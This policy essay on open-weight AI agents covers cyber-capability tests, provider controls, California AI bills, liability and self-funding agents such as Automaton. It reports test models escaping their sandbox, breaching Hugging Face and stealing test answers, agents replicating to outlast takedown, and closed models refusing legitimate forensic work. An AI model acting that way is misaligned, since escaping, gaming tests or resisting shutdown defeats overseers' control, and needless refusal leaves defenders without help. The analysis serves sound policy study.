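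Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the next large open-weight model, narrowed the gap with the best closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the two institutes' joint tests of the model on simulated networks. One network requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

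The network had no active defenders, and the testers gave the model its initial access. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 in the same assessment, but it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target in any of 41 tasks. The most capable closed models did so in an average of 20. Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence, as TechInformed reported.

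GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI ran it as an agent on ten exploit-development tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop such work either. So even for hacking, an operator may not need to remove a model's safeguards if the request avoids openly criminal wording.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run for long periods. AISI calculated the price of an autonomous run of 100 million tokens:

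| Model | Price of one run |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (closed) | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 |

An OpenClaw agent that sends its full history at every wake-up uses about 4.8 million tokens a day. At these rates, that would cost about $4 a day on Opus and 6 cents on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Actual bills would differ because they depend on the mix of input and output text, and because AISI used the developers' advertised prices.

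DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far into the simulated network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older. But on tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Cost often determines how long an agent runs, so the price difference may matter more for a maximizing agent than the gap in ability.

All these measurements date from July 2026. AISI warned that they do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

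### What a closed provider can do to an agent

Nobody seems to have applied all six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' procedure to open-ended agents, but it is easy to outline. The threat is an operator who gives a capable agent an unlimited goal and leaves it running. That risk exists without open weights, since ChaosGPT ran on GPT-4 and many OpenClaw users connect their agents to Claude. The existing defences include measures a closed provider can take against an agent that uses its service. The provider can monitor the agent's traffic, slow it by limiting its account's hourly requests, suspend the account, or withdraw the model, which affects every agent that runs on it.

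A developer that publishes its weights gives up these powers. For the largest models, a hosting company usually still has most of those powers, because few people own the hardware to run such models. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, and CAISI needed rented data-centre chips to test GLM-5.2. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a good home computer, where no company monitors its use.

These powers may not restrain agents much today. Providers use them mainly against misuse such as hacking, and a hacking filter would not flag an agent that sells phone cases around the clock. Kapoor and colleagues saw a similar difficulty even with vulnerability detection, where a provider has to tell legitimate users from malicious ones who send much the same requests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, concedes that closed providers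 see little of what their customers do with the output. A provider that charges by the token also earns more the longer an agent runs. There appear to be no published figures on how often providers slow or suspend agents for pursuing goals that have no limit.

The marginal risk of open weights is probably small at present for ordinary maximizing agents, because closed providers tolerate such agents too. Open weights make a difference once an agent has caused harm and somebody complains. A closed provider can end the agent's access the same day, while an agent on private hardware keeps running until someone finds the operator or the machine.

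The marginal risk would also grow if the law became stricter. Suppose a legislature made closed providers cut off every agent without a spending cap. Operators who disliked the rule would have a reason to move to open weights, and the more thoroughly closed providers enforced it, the stronger that reason would be. Open weights could therefore undermine a future rule even if today's estimate of their marginal risk is low.

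Z.ai and Concordia AI left loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases the risk more than closed release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears. Z.ai has a stake in the question because it publishes open-weight models, but the statement fits what researchers have measured so far. It is still weak reassurance, because the best-known pre-release test did not look for the kind of autonomy that loss of control would involve.

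### Small additions that add up

Even if every estimate of marginal risk is correct, a series of harmless-looking releases can add up to a large change. Suppose a regulator allows any release that scores at most 10 points higher on ExploitBench than the best open-weight model already available. Z.ai's tests put GLM-5.2 at 24.4 per cent, Kimi K3 at 32.2 and GLM-5.3 at 54.4. Kimi K3 would pass, since it adds 7.8 points. GLM-5.3 adds 22.2 and would fail. But developers could reach the same level in three smaller steps:

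| Release | Score | Increase over the best earlier model | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4 | (starting point) | |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2 | 7.8 | Allowed |
| Invented model A | 39.6 | 7.4 | Allowed |
| Invented model B | 47.0 | 7.4 | Allowed |
| Invented model C | 54.4 | 7.4 | Allowed |

After four approvals the best score has risen by 30 points, although the regulator never approved more than 7.8 at once. In general, if c₀ is the starting score and each release becomes the baseline for the next, then

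(c₁ − c₀) + (c₂ − c₁) + … + (cₙ − cₙ₋₁) = cₙ − c₀

Limiting each bracket does not limit the total. The steps can also come from different companies, none of which has taken a large one.

The baseline moved during OpenAI's own test. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through. Against this new baseline, gpt-oss added less risk, though the model itself had not changed. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single release causing a clear jump in risk.

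Measuring against closed models has the same weakness. Z.ai and Concordia AI recommend lighter checks for releases well below the closed frontier. Open-weight models can stay the same number of months behind that frontier for years while improving as fast as closed models do.

A fixed ceiling, say 50 per cent on ExploitBench, would stop model C. One objection is that if one company has already published a model that scores 54, preventing a second from doing so protects hardly anyone and deprives the second company's users of a useful product. That is a good argument for a single developer deciding about a single model, but not for a government that can bind all the developers concerned, because it decides about the whole series of models and should consider the total risk they add. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so no Western legislature can bind them all.

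### Open weights in defence

Kapoor and colleagues' fifth step is to consider what defenders can do. An attack in July 2026 gave some evidence on this. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal prototype, with its usual safeguards turned off or reduced. The models escaped the test environment, broke into Hugging Face and took the test's answers from its database. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal.

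Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruders. Its security team first tried to analyze what they had done with Anthropic's closed Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work (Fortune, 2026). The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The team then used GLM-5.2, running it on its own hardware.

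This contradicts the worked example's assumption that defenders will have better access to the best tools. Willison (2026), a software developer, called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms security. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose company depends on open models, drew the same lesson. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes his statement, which called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere."

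The programmer antirez goes further and ranks open weights as the mildest of AI's risks. He thinks the first serious accident will probably happen inside a leading laboratory, where staff handle new models before testing is finished. He also argues that one employee could leak a closed model, making it as uncontrollable as a published one. Open-weight models, in his account, come out only after testing, and after similarly capable closed models have been available for some time.

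The breach is strong evidence that keeping weights closed does not make a model safe, but weaker evidence that publishing them adds little risk. The intruding models ran without the filters that OpenAI applies to its customers, as any open-weight model does on private hardware. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that those filters would have recognised the activity as unsafe. OpenAI was also able to deactivate the prototype afterwards and restrict access to it, which would have been impossible had the weights been public.

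Closed providers can also give defenders better access. After the breach, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that lets approved security teams use its models for such work. However, a team must get approval before it needs the models, and must usually send its logs to another company. Hugging Face could start using GLM-5.2 without asking anyone and keep the logs on its own machines. GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it did not refuse to handle attack code, but CAISI had listed much the same behaviour as a weakness in the model's safeguards.

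## California's SB 1047 and the case for regulating use

Developers such as OpenAI mostly decide for themselves whether to publish a model's weights. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have limited this discretion by requiring developers of the largest models to consider what strangers might do with copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Many opponents of such bills want the law to leave development unregulated and punish people who use AI to cause harm. With an open-weight agent, that approach depends on finding the operator and having a penalty the operator fears.

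### The duty to shut a model down

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning such a model, using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, would have become the developer of a new covered model. The larger gpt-oss model would have cost about $6 million to train at rental prices, far below the $100 million threshold.

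Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol and build "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant ending the model's training and stopping the model and all its derivatives, but only those "controlled by a developer".

The bill's definition of derivatives included unmodified copies and any copy "combined with other software", which describes a model in a scaffold. An OpenClaw agent running on the downloaded weights of a covered model would therefore have been a derivative, but the bill would not have required the model's developer to be able to shut it down. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) likewise reported that the shutdown duty concerned models that companies "directly control".

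A company that published its weights could thus have met the duty by being able to switch off its own servers. No developer can stop every copy of a model once its weights are published, so a duty to do so would have amounted to a ban on publishing the weights of covered models.

The duties before release were harder to meet. A developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent such harm. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. These duties also applied to derivatives, with no exception for those outside the developer's control. The developer's tests had to address later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards and giving the model tools. The developer also had to take reasonable care that a derivative's actions could be traced to that derivative,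 as far as reasonably possible.

One type of critical harm under SB 1047 was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally, recklessly or with gross negligence. This definition fits a runaway agent, but an agent that cheated customers out of $10 million would have fallen far short of the damage threshold.

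### Why open-weight developers objected

Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* describes an intense backlash against SB 1047 because it covered open models. Meta was then the best-known American publisher of open weights. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote in a letter to lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses", as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

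The release duties explain much of this fear. An open-weight developer cannot correct a mistake after release, and other people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A court might therefore have decided that the only reasonable precaution for a dangerous model was to keep its weights private. The bill required only reasonable care, and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. But a developer could not have known in advance how a court would apply these limits.

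Just Security lists three further arguments from the open-source community: open models speed up innovation, prevent a few companies from holding all the power, and allow outsiders to check them for safety. It replies that audits can also provide transparency, and that closed models have historically advanced the frontier. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI, whose leading models were closed, also opposed the bill, warning that businesses would leave the state. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, called it a "light-touch" measure that matched what companies had already promised to do voluntarily.

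### The veto and SB 53

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a threshold based on size and cost could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions regardless of how the model was used, including whether it worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He did not mention open weights or the shutdown duty.

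The objection about size is a good one for agents, since a cheap model in a goal loop can do more damage than an expensive one that answers homework questions. But it is a reason to cover more models than SB 1047 did. The second objection supports rules on use. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable." In a California State Senate press release, one of the bill's co-sponsors called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

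Exactly a year later, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shows how much stricter:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
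| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop all copies it controls | No duty |
| Release | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer must publish a report on the model |
| Copies outside the developer's control | Developer must take reasonable care before release | No duty to prevent harm |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, then 30 per cent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

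SB 53 applies to open-weight releases because it defines deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone, within 15 days of discovering them. This duty has no exception for copies outside the developer's control, so a developer that learned of a death caused by a downloaded copy would probably have to report it, even though it could not stop the copy.

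The operator of that copy has no duties under SB 53. The legislature acknowledged in the statute that models from smaller companies, or models less advanced than the frontier models, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further laws.

### The case for regulating use

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues for the opposite approach. Perault works for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in the start-ups that would have to comply with rules on development. Perault argues that if someone attacks another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and nobody writes special rules for making hammers. Computers and the basic protocols of the internet developed in the same way, because their makers were free to build them and anyone who used them to break the law was liable.

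On this view, harm happens when somebody uses a model, so a rule on use targets the harm directly. A rule on development makes every developer fill in assessments, including the many whose models are never used to harm anyone, and big companies can afford this more easily than small ones. Existing law forbids fraud, deceptive trading and civil rights violations, whatever tool the offender uses, and ordinary negligence law also applies. Perault concedes that governments may lack prosecutors with the technical training to build such cases.

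a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* adds a rule for deciding who pays. Courts should presume that a person who prompts a model to do something illegal is liable, unless the developer was clearly at fault, for instance by designing the product for wrongdoing. One stated purpose is to protect open-source releases, since a developer that is liable for what strangers do will try to control them. The firm is not against every rule for developers. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* also calls for a national standard on model transparency.

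The guide addresses the objection, from the economics of law, that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A developer can redesign a model, while "users cannot rewrite an LLM's weights". a16z replies that a liable developer would make its product far less useful, for example by refusing whole categories of requests to prevent a few abuses.

a16z could have given a stronger answer for open-weight models. An operator can change the model's weights and can add a spending cap to the scaffold in a minute, so the operator is usually the person who can most easily prevent the harm after release. Only the developer can prevent it before release, by keeping the weights private.

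The comparison with hammers is weaker for agents. A hammer does nothing unless someone is using it, and that person can do only limited damage with it. Legislatures regulate how companies make cars and medicines, partly because suing someone after an accident is a poor substitute for preventing it. After-the-fact enforcement is the norm in most areas of American law, as a16z's guide says, but that doesn't show that it suits an agent that keeps running while its owner sleeps.

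### An offence before any harm

Suppose a man in California downloads a model, connects it to his bank account and tells it to earn as much as it can, with no spending cap or end date. So far he has broken none of the laws that Perault lists. There is no fraud until the agent deceives somebody, and a negligence claim requires an injury.

Some offences can be enforced before anyone suffers a loss. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical owner who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent sends out helpers, some running on open-weight Qwen models, that use default passwords to connect to nearby networks, including a defence contractor's. Nobody has lost any money, but unauthorised access is already a federal crime, and two FBI agents come to the door. Even here, a prosecutor would have trouble proving the owner's state of mind, because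 the owner only agreed to faster internet.

A legislature could make it an offence to run an agent without a spending cap and an end date. This would still regulate use, and like a speed limit, it would apply before any harm occurred. It would be easier to write than a ban on unlimited goals, since a court can check whether a cap existed more easily than it can interpret a prompt. But an agent's settings are on a private computer, where police can't observe them as they can a car's speed on a public road, so police would usually learn of the offence only after the agent had done something else wrong.

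The offence would then mainly help prosecutors and victims after the fact. They would have to show that the cap was missing, which is simpler than proving that the operator should have foreseen a particular fraud. The operator could still add a cap afterwards and claim it had always been there, unless the law also required records that are hard to alter.

The EU's AI Act already places duties on people who use AI, whom it calls deployers. Those using a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. These duties suit agents well, but whether they apply depends on the system's purpose. The high-risk list includes uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that sells phone cases without limit would normally fall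 outside it. The definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, though a hobbyist whose agent earns money might not qualify for that exception.

### Launched and abandoned

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously (*Civil Code section 1714.46*, Public.Law). If the man in California forgot about his agent and it cheated someone six months later, he could not use the defence that he had told it only to earn money and that it committed the fraud on its own.

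The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for senators, found no case in which such a defence had succeeded. It cites a failed attempt by Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

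AB 316 therefore rules out an excuse that courts were already reluctant to accept. Lawyers at Baker Botts call the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It creates no new duty, and the victim still has to prove negligence and causation. Defendants can also argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that somebody else was partly to blame. After business groups objected that the bill might keep out evidence about how an AI system had behaved, the legislature made it explicit that defendants can still make these arguments.

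The wording helps the abandoned agent's victim. The man used the agent when he launched it, and the section sets no date after which he stops counting as a user, so he cannot blame the agent's autonomy. Neither can the people who trained the model, or who stripped its safeguards and published the result, but they can argue that the man is most at fault. He might in turn blame a stranger who changed the agent's instructions, as one researcher changed Ash's in the *Agents of Chaos* study.

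The dispute would probably depend on whether the operator could have foreseen the fraud. An operator who limited the agent could plausibly argue that a large fraud was unforeseeable. That argument is harder for one who removed every limit and stopped watching, though courts have not yet settled how much care an agent's owner owes. The victim would also have to be able to find the operator and sue.

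### What the threat of a lawsuit is worth

Penalties deter people by making them expect to lose more than they gain. A simple measure of deterrence is the probability of being caught multiplied by the penalty. Suppose an agent causes $10 million of harm, and the victims have a 20 per cent chance of identifying its operator. If the operator can pay in full, the operator's expected penalty is 0.2 × $10 million, or $2 million.

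Now suppose the operator owns only $50,000. A court can order this person to pay $10 million but can't collect what isn't there. The expected cost is at most 0.2 × $50,000, or $10,000, a thousandth of the harm. It could be lower, because the victims may also lose in court. (Future wages, which a court might be able to claim, would raise it somewhat.)

| Chance of identification | Operator with $50,000 | Operator with $10 million |
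|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | $10,000 | $2 million |
| 100 per cent | $50,000 | $10 million |

Lawyers call someone who cannot pay a judgment "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this affects behaviour. A person with $30,000 will treat liability for $100,000 the same as liability for $30,000, so raising the award above $30,000 adds no deterrence.

In Shavell's model, a person chooses how much care to take. Care costs x and lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident causes harm H, the best level of care for society minimises

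x + p(x) · H

Shavell assumes that victims always find the person responsible. With a chance q of identification and assets A that are smaller than H, an operator who cares only about expected cost, and who is liable for any harm the agent causes, minimises

x + p(x) · q · A

In the example, H is $10 million and q · A is $10,000. Suppose that having a person approve large transactions would cost the operator $2,000 and cut the probability of the accident from 3 to 1 per cent. The precaution would prevent an expected $200,000 of harm, but it would reduce the operator's own expected cost by only $200, so an operator guided by money alone would not pay for it.

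Shavell found that negligence law gives poor defendants a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability, under which they are liable however careful they were. If approving large transactions counts as proper care, an operator who does so escapes liability and saves the full 3 per cent of $10,000, or $300, which is still far below the $2,000 cost. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan dispute the general claim about negligence in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (2005). They also distinguish defendants nobody finds from defendants who can't pay, which earlier writers had treated as a single problem.

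The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If victims find only one operator in five, a court can restore deterrence by multiplying damages by five, but this works only on operators rich enough to pay the larger sum. Better investigation helps deter both rich and poor operators, though even if the poor operator in the table were certain to be identified, the expected cost would rise only to $50,000.

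Poverty also affects who runs risky agents. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines rules that let people take part in a dangerous activity only if they can cover some of the possible harm. Without such rules, people with few assets take part too often, because others bear most of the loss. If the agent in the example has a 3 per cent chance of causing the accident, potential lawsuits cost its operator an average of $300. The operator therefore gains from launching the agent if it is expected to earn more than that, even though it imposes an average loss of $300,000 on other people.

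This problem is worse with open-weight models than with hammers. A strong model can cause as much damage when run by a poor operator as by a rich one, at least when computing power is cheap. The same is true of rented closed models, but their provider has its own assets and can end the service.

### Prison, insurance and companies

Defenders of use-based law have several answers to this arithmetic, including criminal punishment, which people fear even if they own nothing. If an operator would give up $200,000 to avoid a year in prison, a 20 per cent chance of that sentence adds $40,000 to the expected penalty. Shavell accepts that prison can deter people who would otherwise be careless, but notes that it is expensive for society. Prison also requires a crime, often proof of intent or recklessness, and an operator whom the police can identify and arrest. It therefore works best against a domestic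 operator who knowingly launches a fraudulent agent. It does little against a careless operator who has broken no criminal law, or one in a country that won't extradite.

Compulsory insurance could discourage careless operators too. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 million of harm, a fair premium is $100,000, which an operator with $50,000 can't afford. If better limits on the agent reduce the chance to 1 in 10,000, the premium falls to $1,000. Few operators with $50,000 would buy this insurance voluntarily, because 99.5 per cent of the premium would cover losses above that amount, which they would never have to pay themselves.

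Shavell found that compulsory insurance leads people to take proper care if insurers can observe what they do. If insurers can't, compulsory insurance may make people more careless, because someone else now pays for accidents. An insurer could inspect the settings of an open-weight agent, but the operator could change them the next day. An agent on a hosting company's servers would be easier to monitor. Enforcement would also require a way to detect uninsured agents, since they carry no identifier like a car's number plate.

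A legislature could instead require minimum assets. Shavell objects that this shuts out people who could easily pay for the average loss but not for the worst case. Another option is to make a richer party liable, as employers are for their staff. This reduces risk if the richer party can control the one who causes harm, but an open-weight developer can't control an operator. Making the developer pay could still influence whether it publishes the next model. SB 1047 was an attempt to influence that decision, and a16z's presumption of user liability is meant to prevent such influence.

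The best reply is that companies use many of these agents, probably including most of those handling large sums. A company has an address, a bank account, employees who may talk and assets that a court can seize. For a company worth more than $10 million that is certain to be identified, approving large transactions costs $2,000 and saves $200,000. A duty to cap agents' spending and keep logs would be easy to justify to such a company, and its insurers and auditors could check that it complied.

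This holds for companies that put their own assets at risk. A less scrupulous company could run its agents through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. SB 1047 addressed this for developers by directing courts to disregard the separation between related companies if they had deliberately and unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid liability. A law on operators would need a similar clause.

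### Corporations run by agents

All these penalties depend on connecting an agent's actions to a person. Arbel and colleagues call this the "thin" identity problem and point out that everyone who uses agents has a reason to keep it unsolved, since even a careful operator is safer if nobody can trace the agent. The "thick" identity problem, as they call it, is to work out which AI copies and helpers together count as a single agent with stable goals, so that the law can also give the agent itself a reason to behave.

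One proposal is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which identified humans would own and AI agents would run. The company could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. An agent would need a digital key to act for the company, and could give its helpers limited permissions, such as buying things for up to $100. A public register would list the owners and keys. A bank or shop could check within a fraction of a second whether an agent had authority for a transaction, and a victim could trace the transaction to the owners.

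Arbel and colleagues expect the risk of losing the A-corp's property to deter the agents in charge of it from breaking the law. Every goal takes money and computing power, so an agent that loses these in a lawsuit is less able to achieve its goal. On this reasoning, fines should work particularly well on a maximizing agent, because they take away what it is trying to accumulate. But such an agent would also break the law whenever it expected to gain more than it would lose, and it could not lose more than the A-corp owned. If the A-corp owned $50,000 and the agent had a 20 per cent chance of being caught, its expected loss would again be at most $10,000.

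Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for the human owners, partly to encourage people to register their agents. Courts could still make owners pay personally in some cases, and lawmakers could remove the limit if it caused trouble. An insurance requirement or a minimum amount of capital would address the problem more directly, but it would have the drawbacks Shavell described.

Nothing in the weights or the scaffold would make an operator register an agent. Arbel and colleagues expect many businesses to prefer registered agents, because they want someone to sue if a deal goes wrong. But that preference doesn't protect a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, who never chose to deal with it, and a dishonest agent can present false credentials. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law should eventually require registration for agents that deal with the public, and that governments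 could enforce this by restricting access to markets and computing power. An unregistered agent on a home computer could keep running, but it would have trouble getting paid if banks and shops refused to deal with it.

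## Conway's Automaton and control of payments and accounts

Banks and shops can put pressure only on an agent that depends on them. In February 2026, Conway Research published Automaton, free software for an agent that operates without a bank. The agent holds its own cryptocurrency, spends it on computing power and access to language models, and stops when the balance reaches zero.

### What Automaton does

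A person has to start the Automaton. According to the project's documentation (Conway Research, *Automaton*), the program first generates a cryptocurrency wallet for the agent. The person installing the program then names the agent, writes its first instruction and enters the address of the creator's wallet. A wallet is essentially a secret key, and anyone who holds the key can spend the money, so no bank has to open an account. The agent also uses the wallet to sign in to Conway Cloud, which rents servers and sells model access and domain names without requiring a human account holder. The agent pays in stablecoins, digital tokens that a company issues and promises to exchange for a dollar each.

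From then on, Automaton works much like OpenClaw, running a goal loop and waking on a schedule, except that its behaviour depends on its balance. With enough money, it uses a leading model and wakes often. As the money runs down, it switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops non-essential tasks. When its balance is close to zero, it does little except look for income. An agent with money to spare can rent another server, fund a new wallet and start a "child" with its own instructions.

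The stop at a zero balance is harder to remove than the limits in an ordinary scaffold, because no edit to the software will make Conway Cloud supply computing for free. But the agent's goal still has no limit, because it must always stay solvent and a bigger reserve always makes it less likely to run out of money. The operator can also top up the wallet with a single command.

Automaton comes with a constitution of three laws that require the agent to harm nobody, earn its living honestly and never deceive. The first law takes priority over the agent's own survival. The agent cannot edit the constitution file, and every child agent inherits it. But the licence lets anyone change the software, so an operator can rewrite the laws before the first run.

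Researchers made a similar change to OpenClaw. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi et al., 2026) describes six agents built on OpenClaw and run on the open internet for about twelve weeks. OpenClaw's standard instructions told the agents not to pursue "self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April the team deleted this clause and told the agents that they were artificial life. The agents then became much more active without being prompted by a message, but the team changed other things too and cannot say how much the deletion contributed. The team saw no attempts to capture resources or escape containment, but people were monitoring the agents and could halt any of them.

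### The founder's claims and an earlier agent

Conway Research presents Automaton as the first AI able to support, copy and improve itself with no human involved. The code provides for all of this, but that doesn't show that any agent has done it. The founder, Sigil Wen, claimed in an interview that thousands of agents were already running by themselves and had used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). That is evidence that the agents spend money, but not that they earn any. Bankless noted that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud worked at any meaningful scale, and there appear to be no published accounts of an automaton that has covered its costs.

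Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, the system Automaton's wallets use, objected to the whole idea in a reply to Wen that ForkLog reproduced. He argued that such agents put more distance between AI and human feedback, and that for now they produce "slop" instead of solving people's problems.

Agents had held money before. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that became known in 2024, managed a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and the BBC later reported that it had become a millionaire. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an early example of an agent that partly funds itself. The paper notes that most such agents have a single source of income, typically a joke currency known as a meme coin. That income depends on public curiosity, which will probably decline as more agents try the same thing.

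### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues arrange agents by how much they still need a human sponsor:

1. A sponsor supplies the agent's money, accounts and computing power, and can end it by shutting down the program or withdrawing its access.
2. The agent holds its own money and earns enough to cover its costs, but it runs on one host. Closing that host stops it, however rich it is.
3. The agent sets up copies on other machines, and survives if new copies appear faster than others are taken down.
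4. The agent also changes its own tools and strategies when a platform blocks it or a source of income dries up.

Automaton's code includes a wallet, replication and self-modification, so it has features of all four levels. But an automaton that never covers its costs is still at the first level in practice, because it runs only as long as someone keeps depositing money.

An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue over some period, E[R], is at least as large as five kinds of cost:

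E[R] ≥ model use + tools + hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models small budgets of real stablecoins to buy data, some of it from simulated sellers who tried to cheat them. They counted as waste the full cost of a failed payment task and 20 per cent of the cost of a research answer that scored 80 out of 100. With spending split equally between the two kinds of work, Claude Fable 5.2 wasted $21.00 of every $100 and GPT-6 Luna wasted $70.80.

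Suppose a job pays $5 and each attempt costs $2.55: $2.00 for the model, 30 cents for tools, 20 cents for hosting and 5 cents in fees. An agent that wastes 21 per cent of its spending pays $2.55 ÷ 0.79, or $3.23, for each completed job and makes a profit of $1.77. One that wastes 70.8 per cent pays $8.73 and loses $3.73. These estimates are rough because the waste figures include answers that were partly right. Chen and colleagues also work for a company that operates the payment and model gateway used in the tests.

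Agents can also lose money to dishonest sellers. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agent paid again in 52 of 108 cases. The open-weight GLM 5.3 passed 12 of the 26 tasks that included such traps, while GPT-6 Astra passed all 26.

### What real agents have earned

Published accounts of agents that had to find their own income are few, and most of them are discouraging:

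| Agent | Period | Reported cost | Reported income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blog-writing agent | 1 week | Not given | About $200 |
| Kai | 12 days | Not given | $0 |
| Sami | 58 days | $870 | $50 |

The blog-writing agent published more than 2,000 posts, according to a LinkedIn post by its builder that Qu and colleagues cite. They also quote a running cost of about one dollar an hour for the model MiniMax-M2.5. At that rate, a week of continuous work would cost $168, leaving $32 for everything else. The builder chose to report this one good week, so it is weak evidence of how the agent would do over the following month.

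Kai is an AI agent whose owner gave it a server, about $10 in cryptocurrency and the task of covering its own costs. According to *12 Days as an Autonomous AI Agent* (kai-agent-free, 2026), a log written in Kai's name, it tried sites that offer small bounties for jobs, but few of the jobs paid, and those that did attracted between 50 and more than 180 proposals each. Kai also built an email service for other agents but was its only user.

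Sami is one of the six OpenLife agents. Masumori and colleagues gave the agents a starting balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going before it ran out, so from 9 May the team paid an allowance of $15 a day. The figures in the table come from *What $15 a Day Buys You*, a post by samiopenlife in the agent's name. On these figures, Sami covered about 6 per cent of its costs, though the cost estimate is approximate because it applies the allowance to all 58 days. The $50 came from a one-off project. The first income that any of the six earned outside an assigned task was $5, from a stranger who bought Sami's book of essays on day 85.

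Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents and their surroundings. Models that competently solve assigned problems were much worse at finding problems whose solutions would keep them running. Agents also had few ways to get paid on the internet. Qu and colleagues are more optimistic about single tasks. They interpret benchmark results as showing that agents can earn more than they cost on such tasks, but concede that these tests do not require an agent to work continuously in an open market.

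This evidence is from 2025 and the first half of 2026, and newer models may earn more. Falling costs could matter sooner. At the UK AI Security Institute's prices, an OpenClaw agent on the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro costs about 6 cents a day, not counting the server. The $5 from Sami's book would pay for nearly three months of that, although a cheaper model might not have written a book that anyone bought. One OpenLife agent already ran on a local copy of Google's open-weight Gemma 4.

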